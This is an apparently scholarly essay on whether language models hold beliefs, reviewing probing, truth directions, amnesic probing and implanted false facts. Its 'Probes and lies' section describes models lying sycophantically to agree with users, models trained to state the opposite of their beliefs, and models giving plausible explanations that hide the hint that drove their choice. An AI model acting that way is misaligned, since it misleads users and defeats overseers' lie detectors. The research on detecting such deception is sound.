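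*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to get the same effect without training a new model for each fact. The researchers began each training document with a marked statement of the fact it assumed, so that the model would learn to treat any statement in that position as true. The trained model stuck to such statements better than an ordinary model given them in its prompt, but it abandoned them under repeated objections more easily than models trained on thousands of documents about a single fact.

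Generality is the closest of the three measures to Stich's integration. Robustness is harder to interpret, because a model that repeats an implanted claim no matter what anyone says may be repeating it without believing it. Internal similarity depends on what probes can detect, and a probe might not distinguish two facts even if only one of them affects the model's other conclusions.

### One fact in two places

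Even within a single prompt, a model can store the same information in two places but be able to answer questions from only one of them. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters in sequence. From the activations on each character's description, a probe could read both that character's main trait and the previous character's. The model represented the two along nearly unrelated directions, which the paper calls the current-entity and prior-entity *slots*. If Alice is tall and Bob comes next, "tall" is in the current-entity slot on the words about Alice and in the prior-entity slot on the words about Bob.

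To find out what the model uses each slot for, they changed its activations on short lists of characters. Changing the activations at the words about Alice changed the model's answers about whether anyone on the list was tall and what the tall character was called. Changing them at the words about Bob hardly affected these answers, although the probe could find Alice's height there. But the model did use the prior-entity slot for some things. Adding a trait to it that conflicted with Bob's made the model more likely to answer that two neighbors on the list had opposite traits.

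This is unusually clear evidence that a model can use one representation for a narrow range of tasks and a second one with the same content for others. The model can report that Alice is tall, but it doesn't do so from the copy on Bob's words. Similarly, Stich's linguist has a belief about a rule as well as the stored rule. So we have to ask whether a particular state is isolated, as well as whether the model can report the information.

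A test by Bogdan and Lindsey bears on whether the model ignores the second copy only because the first one is available. The sentence "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" encourages a model to attach two people to the word "food". After reading this and a similar sentence about drinks, Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance at saying who prepares what, and several much larger models made many mistakes. Most models were nearly perfect when four separate sentences gave the same facts. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually got even the combined sentences right, so the limit doesn't apply to all models of this general kind.

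### What models say about their own processing

Grammar was Stich's main example, and researchers can test language models' answers about it. A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, and it usually gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one. Researchers can also ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) compared these probabilities with the answers from 21 open-source models.

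Song and colleagues tested for introspection by asking whether a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than those of another model with nearly identical knowledge. They needed this comparison because a model's answers and probabilities could match simply because both were correct. They found no evidence that the answers predicted the model's own probabilities better. The models may have learned to answer questions about grammar partly from what people write about grammar, and to produce grammatical text from all their training text. They would then resemble the linguist who believes a rule without having got it from their own language system.

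A model's account of its arithmetic seems to come from such a separate source. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of components estimates the size of the sum, while another computes that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model gave the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

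The model's explanation was false, but it is less clear that the model had a belief-like state that it failed to report, since a method of adding is a way of moving between states rather than a state itself. The intermediate results, such as the rough estimate, are better candidates for subdoxastic states. To learn whether they are isolated, researchers would have to ask the model for them directly and then check whether its answer comes from the same activations. Asking the model to show its work wouldn't be enough, since it would probably write out the method taught in school.

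A model's activations can sometimes distinguish the right answer to a factual question from wrong ones even when the model fails to produce it. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines a model's knowledge of an answer as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one ranks higher. Ranking the answers with a probe trained on the model's activations gave scores about 40 percent higher, on average, than ranking them by the probabilities the model gave them. In extreme cases, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, but the model didn't produce it once in a thousand attempts. The probe used activations from when the model read the answers, so these results don't show that the model could have retrieved the right answer from the question alone.

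### Conclusions nobody wrote down

Despite these failures, models can connect separate pieces of text to work out facts that no training document states. In one experiment from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model on the distances between known cities and a city referred to only by a number. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it, without any written reasoning. In another experiment, models fine-tuned only on a function's inputs and outputs could describe the function and compute its inverse.

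To name the city, the model had to combine information from many separate documents with geography it had already learned. It could then use the result in ways it was not trained on, which is fairly good evidence of integration. The method was unreliable, especially with smaller models and more complicated facts. It may succeed where two-hop questions fail because the model combines the facts during training. Representing the unknown city as Paris helps a model predict hundreds of distances, and it makes everything the model has learned about Paris available at once. Combining the two facts about a couple doesn't help in the same way, since the model can predict each of them separately.

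Models can also describe habits they acquired in training. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a model fine-tuned on insecure code could state that the code it writes is insecure, although nobody had trained it to describe itself. This is similar to a typist learning a new keyboard layout and then being able to recite it without looking.

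This may take very little integration. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) produced this kind of self-description with a rank-one change to a weight matrix, the smallest possible low-rank change. They also found that adding a single vector to the activations reproduced nearly all the trained behavior. One vector that stands for something like "insecure" could make a model both write bad code and use the word when describing its code. The representations for different kinds of task were also independent of one another. So the same information reaches both behavior and report, but we can't assume that the model could use it to decide, say, whether to recommend itself for a job at a bank.

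Models are also limited in how well they can predict their own behavior. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions. The models failed when the answer would have been long, perhaps because they predicted it by silently running through it, as a typist might find a key by miming the keystroke. They were also no better than other models at predicting whether a user's hint would sway them.

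### Architecture, training data or weak retrieval?

Some limits come from the architecture. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models from scratch on questions with two, three or four hops. The number of layers the models needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, as expected if each lookup must follow the previous one, and the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially. GPT-6 Astra reportedly passes its activations through some layers more than once, which would give it several chances to look up a fact, though its better results may have other causes.

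Architecture can't be the whole explanation, because the same model can succeed with countries and fail with years. Nor can retrieval, because models also fail when the prompt contains all the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) trained 64 models from scratch, with up to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on a prompt of seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three each said that someone else was born in the same year as one of these people, and the last asked when one of those others was born. The models were nearly perfect when the prompt stated the year directly, but most of them stayed close to the 33 percent expected from guessing among the three years. Only the largest transformers reached about 50 percent, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage.

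In the same line of research, much smaller transformers quickly became almost perfect at following chains of facts when their training data contained many such chains. So the architecture allows this kind of reasoning, but models learn it slowly from ordinary web text. The researchers recommend including simple multi-hop examples from early in training.

Training data also accounts for much of the trouble with recall, since varied biographies and text that states facts in both directions both reduce it. Shi's edited models, by contrast, could already take the second step but lacked the new fact in a form that this step could use. Fine-tuning them on worked multi-step examples didn't help and left accuracy on these questions at 27 to 34 percent. When a model fails to combine two facts, it is worth checking whether it can combine others of the same kind, because if it can, the new fact may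 be in the wrong form.

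## What does it show when a probe reads information out of a network?

Some of the failures described so far were discovered because a probe found information that a model wasn't using. One probe could read a physical system's energy from a network whose predictions hardly depended on it. Another found Alice's height in activations that had little effect on the model's answers about her. To interpret these findings, we need to understand how probes work.

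### Training a linear probe

Suppose you want to know whether a model distinguishes true statements about cities from false ones. You collect sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", label each one true or false, and run them through the model. For each sentence, you record the residual stream at one layer, usually at the last token, since that position can take in information from all the earlier ones. The probe's only input is these recorded numbers.

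Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a standard formula for a linear probe:

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, μ is the average activation over the training sentences, and w contains one weight for each number in h. The probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and σ turns the total into a probability. Training adjusts w until the probe gives high probabilities to the true sentences and low ones to the false sentences. The model's own weights don't change. We can think of w as a direction in the space of activations, and of the probe as measuring how far each activation lies along that direction.

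You then test the probe on sentences it wasn't trained on. Researchers often report the result as an AUROC, which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe scores every false sentence above every true one.

A nonlinear probe is a small neural network with at least one layer of its own between the activations and the answer. It can combine the activations in more complicated ways than a linear probe can, which is both an advantage and a weakness.

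### Four different claims

When a probe succeeds, one might conclude any of the following:

- The information is present in the activations.
- It is easy to extract.
- The network uses it.
- The network can use it for many purposes.

The presence of information in a network means little by itself, because the input may already determine it, as it did the energy of the physical system. A linear probe that works on new examples also shows that the information is easy to extract, at least for a linear probe. It doesn't show that the network uses the information. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) includes use among its four requirements for a belief-like representation. Stich's idea of integration requires the last claim on the list.

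The claims don't form a neat ladder, because a network can also use information that a linear probe can't extract.

### One bit and two readers

Suppose a network represents whether a statement is true with a bit, y, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. It also has a bit, k, which is 0 or 1 equally often whatever y is. One coordinate of the activation contains k, and the other contains y XOR k, which is 1 if y and k differ and 0 if they are the same.

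| y | k | First coordinate (y XOR k) | Second coordinate (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Neither coordinate alone carries any information about y, but the two together determine it, because y is 1 exactly when they differ. The mutual information between the activation and y, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, is therefore one bit.

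A linear probe can't get at this bit. If it gives the two coordinates the weights w₁ and w₂ and adds a constant b, its scores for the two rows where y is 1 add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b. Its scores for the two rows where y is 0 add up to the same amount. The probe can't raise its average score for true statements without raising it equally for false ones, so training does best by setting both weights to zero and giving every statement a probability of 0.5. The probe is then right 50 percent of the time. (You could draw a line by hand that gets three of the four rows right, but the usual training objective penalizes confident mistakes and doesn't favor such a line.)

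A nonlinear probe with only two hidden units can be right 100 percent of the time. If a is the first coordinate, the probe can compute max(0, a − k) + max(0, k − a), which equals y in every row.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that takes the reader into account. Let V be the set of predictors that the reader is able to use. The usable information that X gives this reader about Y is

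I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y | X) = inf E[−log₂ f[x](y)], taken over all f in V

The term f[x](y) is the probability that the predictor f gives to the correct answer y when given x. Its negative logarithm is a penalty that grows as this probability falls, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can approach. The symbol ∅ means that the predictor gets no input. In our example, a predictor with no input has a penalty of one bit. Linear probes do no better when given the activation, so the usable information is zero for them and one bit for a reader that can use the nonlinear probe. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is the same as mutual information.

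Xu and colleagues compare this to intercepting an enemy's encrypted messages, which may contain all the details of a plan but be useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. Decrypting a message adds usable information without adding mutual information. Similarly, a later layer could compare the two coordinates and write y into a separate coordinate. The network would contain no more information about y than before, but a linear probe could now read y. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) likewise notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can contain a lot of information even if a given reader can use little of it.

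The cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued for a related view in 1990. He thought that information is explicit for a system if the system can obtain it in a small, fixed amount of computation. We usually call information explicit if we can see it written down somewhere, but by Kirsh's definition that isn't enough. "The cube root of 125" and "5" pick out the same number, but most readers have to do some work to get from the first to the second. Explicitness therefore depends on the reader and comes in degrees.

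Information can be explicit for one part of a system and not for another. The position of the N key is fully explicit for whatever moves a typist's finger, but not for the typist trying to fill in a blank keyboard. Similarly, a linear probe shows only what is explicit for the probe itself. To draw conclusions about reasoning, we need to know what is explicit for the parts of the network that reason.

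### Did the probe do the work itself?

A more powerful probe is less likely to miss information, but it may learn to work out the answer from other information in the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to check for this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict the tags. A probe can succeed at this *control task* only by memorizing which tag goes with which word. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

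| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe learned random labels almost as well as grammatical ones, so its high accuracy on grammar is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Selectivity, the difference between those two accuracies, can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

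A control task doesn't entirely separate the probe's contribution from the model's, because a probe can memorize each word's random tag only if the activations identify the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a different kind of probe, which scored 74 percent on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's standard, it was the least selective probe tested, although another comparison had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that the representation contributes nothing when the tags are random.

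This suggests choosing a control to match the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with probes that predict whether transplanting a state from a model's chain of thought will recover the right answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other, so they were detecting more than position.

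A highly selective probe can still miss information that the network could use, so selectivity shouldn't be the only goal. In the XOR example, a linear probe would be unlikely to construct the answer itself, but it would also miss a bit that the next layer could easily use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats low selectivity as a sign that we can't tell what a probe has relied on. This seems better than treating it as evidence that the information is missing.

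### Removing the information

To find out whether a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers can remove that information and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT, a model that predicts words, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe for a property, then removed the part of each activation vector h that lay along the direction the probe had found. For a direction w of length 1, this means replacing h with h − (w · h)w. They then trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label.

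Any large change to the activations may harm a model, so as a control the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. Before any directions were removed, BERT predicted 94 percent of the words correctly. This figure is high because the words themselves were in its input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removing it | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
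| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could usually tell where phrases began, but BERT predicted words just as well without this information. Across the six properties in the study, how well a probe could read a property did not correlate significantly with how much removing it affected BERT's word predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may already have used the phrase information in an earlier layer. The result therefore applies only to the part of the network after the removal.

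The larger effects in the table are less reliable than they look. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test for detailed part of speech and found that removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones. The method had removed 765 directions from activations that have only 768 numbers, leaving little to predict words with. The paper then used LEACE, a newer method that erases everything a linear probe could extract while changing the activations as little as possible. LEACE removed only 45 directions, and accuracy fell from 94 to 71 percent, while removing 45 random directions had almost no effect. So BERT does use part of speech, but the original experiment greatly exaggerated how much.

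Even a precise method of this kind removes only what a linear probe could find. In the XOR example it would remove nothing, and a later layer could still use y. If removing a property makes no difference, the network may not need it, or may still encode it in another form.

### How interventions can mislead

As BERT's collapse under random removal illustrates, an intervention can put a network into a state that no real input would produce, and we may learn little from its behavior in that state about how it normally works. Researchers can reduce this risk by inserting activations from another real input instead of deleting directions. But if they replace only part of an activation, the result may still be a combination that never occurs naturally.

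An intervention can also work through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose that coordinate A is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later layer uses it. Coordinate B is 0 for every ordinary input, but changing it would affect later layers. A probe along the diagonal between A and B separates true statements from false ones perfectly because of A. Now take a false statement, with A = −1 and B = 0, and move it along the diagonal until it has the same score as a true one, at A = 0 and B = 1. The output changes because of B, although the network had never used either coordinate to represent truth. We could discover this by changing A and B separately, or by noticing that B never varies on ordinary inputs.

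A probe won't necessarily read the part of a representation that affects the network's behavior. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, most of a concept's effect on the model's reports came from a small part of its representation.

Finally, an intervention may change only the behavior that the experimenters measured. If they had tested the second copy of Alice's height only on comparisons between neighbors, they would have correctly concluded that the model uses this copy. But they might also have wrongly assumed that the model could use it to say who is tall.

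### Looking for truth without labels

Researchers have worked hard on probes for truth, partly because they hope to detect when a model outputs a statement that its own activations mark as false. But a probe trained on statements that people have checked and labeled may learn what people believe rather than what the model represents as true.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by relying on logic. They gave the model each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". A probe turned the two activations into probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that the answer was right. Training then minimized

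L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second term keeps the probe from giving both answers a probability of 0.5. To stop the probe from simply detecting the word "Yes", they first subtracted the average activation for each word.

This method, *contrast-consistent search*, was right 71.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. When the prompt began with wrong answers to other questions, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the method's accuracy didn't fall. This was promising, but most of the models weren't misled by such prompts.

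Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the logic doesn't single out truth. If h is any feature of a question that is either 1 or 0, such as whether the question mentions an animal, a probe can give p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then [h − h]², which is zero, and the second is also zero because one of the two probabilities is always 0. A probe for animals can therefore achieve the same loss as a perfect probe for truth.

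The theorem doesn't determine which feature training will find, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this too. They ended each prompt about whether a movie review was positive with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Contrast-consistent search often learned to tell the two words apart, and its accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In another experiment, the prompt included an opinion of the review from Alice, described as an expert whom everyone copies. The probe learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

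The prompts were artificial, but they show that the method tends to find whatever is most prominent in the activations. The experiment with Alice is more worrying, because a language model often has to keep track of what various people think, and their beliefs satisfy the same rules of logic as what the model itself might be said to believe.

### Why "not" causes trouble

Training a probe on labeled statements doesn't solve the problem either. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained nonlinear probes on true and false statements about animals, cities and other subjects. The probes classified new statements about scientific facts with 81 to 83 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, worse than guessing, on negated versions of these statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Training on the original facts and on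 negated statements about companies raised it only to between 53 and 60 percent. The probes had apparently learned something that usually goes with truth, such as whether the words in a sentence belong together.

The XOR example helps explain this, because adding "not" makes a true sentence false and a false one true. If a layer represents whether the sentence would be true without "not", and separately whether "not" is there, it has enough information to determine whether the sentence is true. But a single linear probe can't work that out from the two separate features.

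Poulis and colleagues found something close to this in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. A probe trained on sentences without "not" was almost perfect on similar sentences from layer 4 onward. But on negated sentences its AUROC was near 0 between layers 4 and 10, meaning it almost always scored false sentences above true ones. In the middle layers, a probe trained the same way worked on both kinds of sentence. The model seems to have combined the two pieces of information by then, so a linear probe can read truth from the result. This can't be the whole explanation for Levinstein and Herrmann's results, since they used the last few layers of an older model.

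*Truth is Universal* addressed the problem of negation differently, with a classifier that correctly labeled 94 percent of simple statements. According to Poulis and colleagues, the paper identified two directions, one for truth in general and one that reverses when "not" is present. They think this describes a stage in the model's processing, because the two directions were about equally strong at the layer the paper examined, and the general one dominated in later layers.

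They also found that truth directions are most reliable for facts a model can simply recall. For arithmetic and for counting cities in a list, probes could read truth only from later layers, and they transferred less well as the number of steps increased. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the directions. So a probe may be detecting a judgment that the model makes only when asked.

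Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, used the XOR structure to prevent a probe from relying on surface features of the answers. They had three small models answer trivia questions and added the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe had to classify this word as accurate or inaccurate. Since every kind of answer appeared equally often with each word, the probe couldn't succeed by detecting long answers or a confident style.

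The best linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.71. They would have done no better than chance if the activations had represented the correctness of the answer and the added word only separately, so the models had already done part of the comparison. Small nonlinear probes reached 0.69 to 0.76. On two sets of questions they hadn't been trained on, they scored 0.68 to 0.74 and 0.57 to 0.68, usually better than conventional probes. This is good evidence that the models represent something about whether their answers are correct, but the scores are too low to rely on a single reading.

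### Probes and lies

Larger models give clearer results, but only for some kinds of falsehood. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B with statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. But the probes did barely better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model changed its answer to agree with a user.

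A probe trained on all the kinds together, including sycophantic lies, worked well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has some directions that separate true from false in general and others that do so only for particular subjects. A probe trained on one subject may find a mixture of the two, so its failure on other subjects doesn't show that no general direction exists. But having to train on every kind of lie is a serious limitation, because researchers can't collect examples of kinds they haven't thought of.

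To test a lie detector, we need cases where we already know what the model believes. According to AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, many earlier test models didn't provide such cases, which makes both the successes and the failures of detectors hard to interpret. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, therefore used 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, and confirmed their beliefs from their chains of thought. When models were prompted to lie, two kinds of activation probe had worked better on more capable models, but both did much worse on the 13 trained models. A second model that read the chains of thought did well, partly because Cooney had chosen beliefs that were visible there. The trained models used the hidden information in their written reasoning, so the probes' failure can't mean that the information was isolated or missing.

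Training a whole model to detect its own lies has a similar problem. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports that training raised a model's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but that it reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some of the "lies" may not have been lies. In one of their tests, a star marked the right answer in several examples and then a wrong answer in the real question. Models often chose the starred answer and gave a plausible reason that didn't mention the star. If the process that wrote the explanation had no access to what determined the choice, the explanation was a mistake rather than a lie, like a typist's wrong account of where the keys are. The study didn't examine the activations, so this is still a guess.

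### Does the model use what truth probes find?

Ying and colleagues also tested whether their directions affect a model's answers. They pushed the activations of a smaller Llama model along each direction on 1,024 factual questions, and measured how much this raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one. The directions for particular subjects raised it slightly, by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it slightly, by 0.07.

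This may be because the general direction includes information about sycophancy, which is irrelevant to these questions. Ying and colleagues also suggest that the general direction may just be a sum of the narrower ones, and that only the narrower ones influence the output. In that case, a probe could read truth in general from the model, but the model wouldn't use it. The effects were small, and all the questions were about facts, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of these directions also affects the model's plans or how readily it corrects a user.

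## When does an internal representation count as something the network believes?

Even if a model relies on a direction that separates true statements from false ones, we still have to decide whether it believes what the direction encodes. Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for calling a representation belief-like are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each of which is a matter of degree. They look for beliefs inside the model partly because its behavior gives us less evidence than a person's does. For example, we can find out how confident people are in a forecast by offering them bets, but we can't test a language model this way because it can't collect winnings.

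### Four conditions for belief

*Accuracy* means that what we decode is mostly true on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs, such as which country Paris is in. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it does so well, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't explain that. The model doesn't have to be right about everything. If you were trying to understand someone who spoke an unknown language, you would assume they were right about whether it was raining, but you wouldn't make the same assumption about their views on monetary policy.

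Researchers can test a probe's accuracy only on settled facts. True statements about those facts also tend to be easy to look up and to match what most Westerners believe. A probe that detects one of these properties instead of truth would pass the test but mislead us about disputed questions, where we most want to know what the model believes.

*Coherence* means that the decoded beliefs fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same truth value, and the decoding method should also work for longer sentences built from simpler ones. We can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's confidence that it is even and its confidence that it is odd should add up to 1. Coherence alone is not enough, because the statements that are true in a consistent novel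 also fit together.

*Uniformity* means that the same decoding method works for cities, numbers and job candidates. Herrmann and Levinstein include this condition mainly for our benefit. A model might track truth in a different way for every subject, but then we couldn't read its beliefs about a subject we hadn't already studied.

*Use* means the model uses the representation as one uses a belief. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper or an apple. Suppose researchers then push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that the representation guided its advice.

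It is harder to test whether a model uses a representation as a belief than to test whether it uses one for grammar. If we change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, we know that "is" should become more likely as the next word. But a model can use a true belief to inform people or to deceive them, depending on whether it is honest, so we can't predict the effect of changing a belief without knowing what else is going on in the model.

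### Could an isolated state meet all four?

Othello-GPT is a useful test case. This network learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without any description of the board or the rules. Goldstein and Levinstein report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that probes could use its activations to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When experimenters changed the activations to encode a different board, the network's moves changed to fit that board.

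The network's representation of the board is accurate and reasonably coherent, and it covers the whole board. The network uses it, but only to predict which moves can come next. The network has no other task in which the position of a black piece could matter, so the representation has nothing like the range of uses that Stich expected of a belief.

One could reply that this representation isn't uniform because it covers only one subject. So imagine a language model that marks every sentence it reads, on any subject, as true or false, but uses the mark only when someone asks whether the sentence is true. The marks could be accurate, coherent and uniform. Changing the mark on "It is raining" would change the model's answer when asked whether that sentence is true, but not its advice about taking an umbrella. A representation can therefore be uniform, because it covers many subjects, without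 being inferentially integrated, because the model can use it for only one purpose.

Coherence doesn't guarantee integration either. Two thermometers in the same room agree because both respond to the temperature, not because either affects the other. Similarly, a model's representations could fit together because each is accurate, even if the model never combines them.

The remaining condition is use, which requires a representation to play "a role appropriate for belief". If that role includes contributing to almost any relevant conclusion, as Stich thought, then the condition requires integration and the imaginary model fails it. But a researcher who checks only one kind of answer won't find this failure. The umbrella example is a good start because the altered premise affects a conclusion about something else, what to carry. A researcher could then ask what a shop should stock before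 a storm, or whether a character in a story will arrive wet. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that nobody yet has comprehensive tests of use across subjects and tasks.

### How well do current models do?

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four conditions, using linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models distinguished true from false statements well, and pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed their behavior. Coherence was only moderate. Training probes on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects. The results were especially good for single attention heads.

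Mendozza and Søgaard think this supports the view that models can have beliefs, at least on some standard accounts. The result on use matters most, since it counters the worry that truth directions might have no effect. Showing integration as well would require the same change to coherently affect many unrelated kinds of answer.

Beliefs also have to be fairly stable. In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested this in 16 open-source models with true statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. They tried to disturb the models' classification of these statements with others that are neither true nor false. Some were about things the researchers made up, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." Others came from well-known fiction, such as the statement that Bikini Bottom is in the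 Pacific Ocean.

In one experiment, they trained a probe to pick out true statements, then retrained it with the made-up or fictional statements labeled as true too. In another, they put 100 of these statements in the prompt and asked the model whether a real fact was true. The table shows how many of the true statements lost their classification as true:

| Test | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
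| Probe, made-up statements | 2.1% | 4.5% | 32.7% |
| Probe, fiction | 0.4% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Prompt, made-up statements | 36.3% | 27.1% | 21.4% |
| Prompt, fiction | 26.1% | 24.6% | 18.4% |

The results with prompts are worse than they look because the models had accepted only 40 to 61 percent of the true statements to begin with. The made-up statements made them stop accepting more than half of those. A person who believes that Surat is in India doesn't stop believing it after reading about Norminsk. However, the researchers didn't try a prompt with 100 ordinary statements, so part of the effect may come from having any long list in the prompt.

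The probe results mean something different, because retraining a probe doesn't change the model. They show that the models represent unfamiliar statements much as they represent true ones, so a probe that accepts unfamiliar statements as true has to draw its boundary in a different place. This is a reason to be careful with probes, but it isn't evidence that a model's beliefs changed.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that models rarely satisfy a formal theory of coherent belief exactly, and recommends measuring how close they come. This seems reasonable, since people aren't perfectly coherent either.

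### Storing information and aiming at truth

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that not all stored information is belief. You can learn what a word means from a dictionary, or which animals passed by from their tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything.

They don't think representation is enough for belief either. They count a state as a belief only if truth is part of its standard of correctness. If you imagine being the head chef of a French restaurant, it isn't a defect that what you imagine is false, but it would be if you believed it.

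Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, and a false picture of the world would serve that purpose if it predicted the text well. They therefore conclude that models with only this training generally have no beliefs. Later training can reward truthful answers, which may give some internal states the function of being true. Connecting a model to a camera, or choosing true text to train it on, might do the same.

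Herrmann and Levinstein reject a similar argument against belief in language models. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, not for having true beliefs, but we came to track the truth because it helps. A model could likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues would answer that even if tracking the truth helps with prediction, that doesn't make truth the standard by which an internal state succeeds or fails.

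Whoever is right, aiming at truth can't be what separates beliefs from subdoxastic states. The part of the visual system that registers disparity also has the function of registering it correctly, so a wrong value is an error. Requiring a state to aim at truth may exclude imaginings and guesses, but it doesn't exclude an isolated state that accurately tracks the world for a single purpose.

### Belief as a pattern in behavior

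Goldstein and Levinstein compare two views of belief. For *representationalists*, a belief is an internal representation that plays the right causal role. For *interpretationists*, something has beliefs if attributing beliefs and desires to it best explains what it does. Its desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. Dispositional views are similar to interpretationism.

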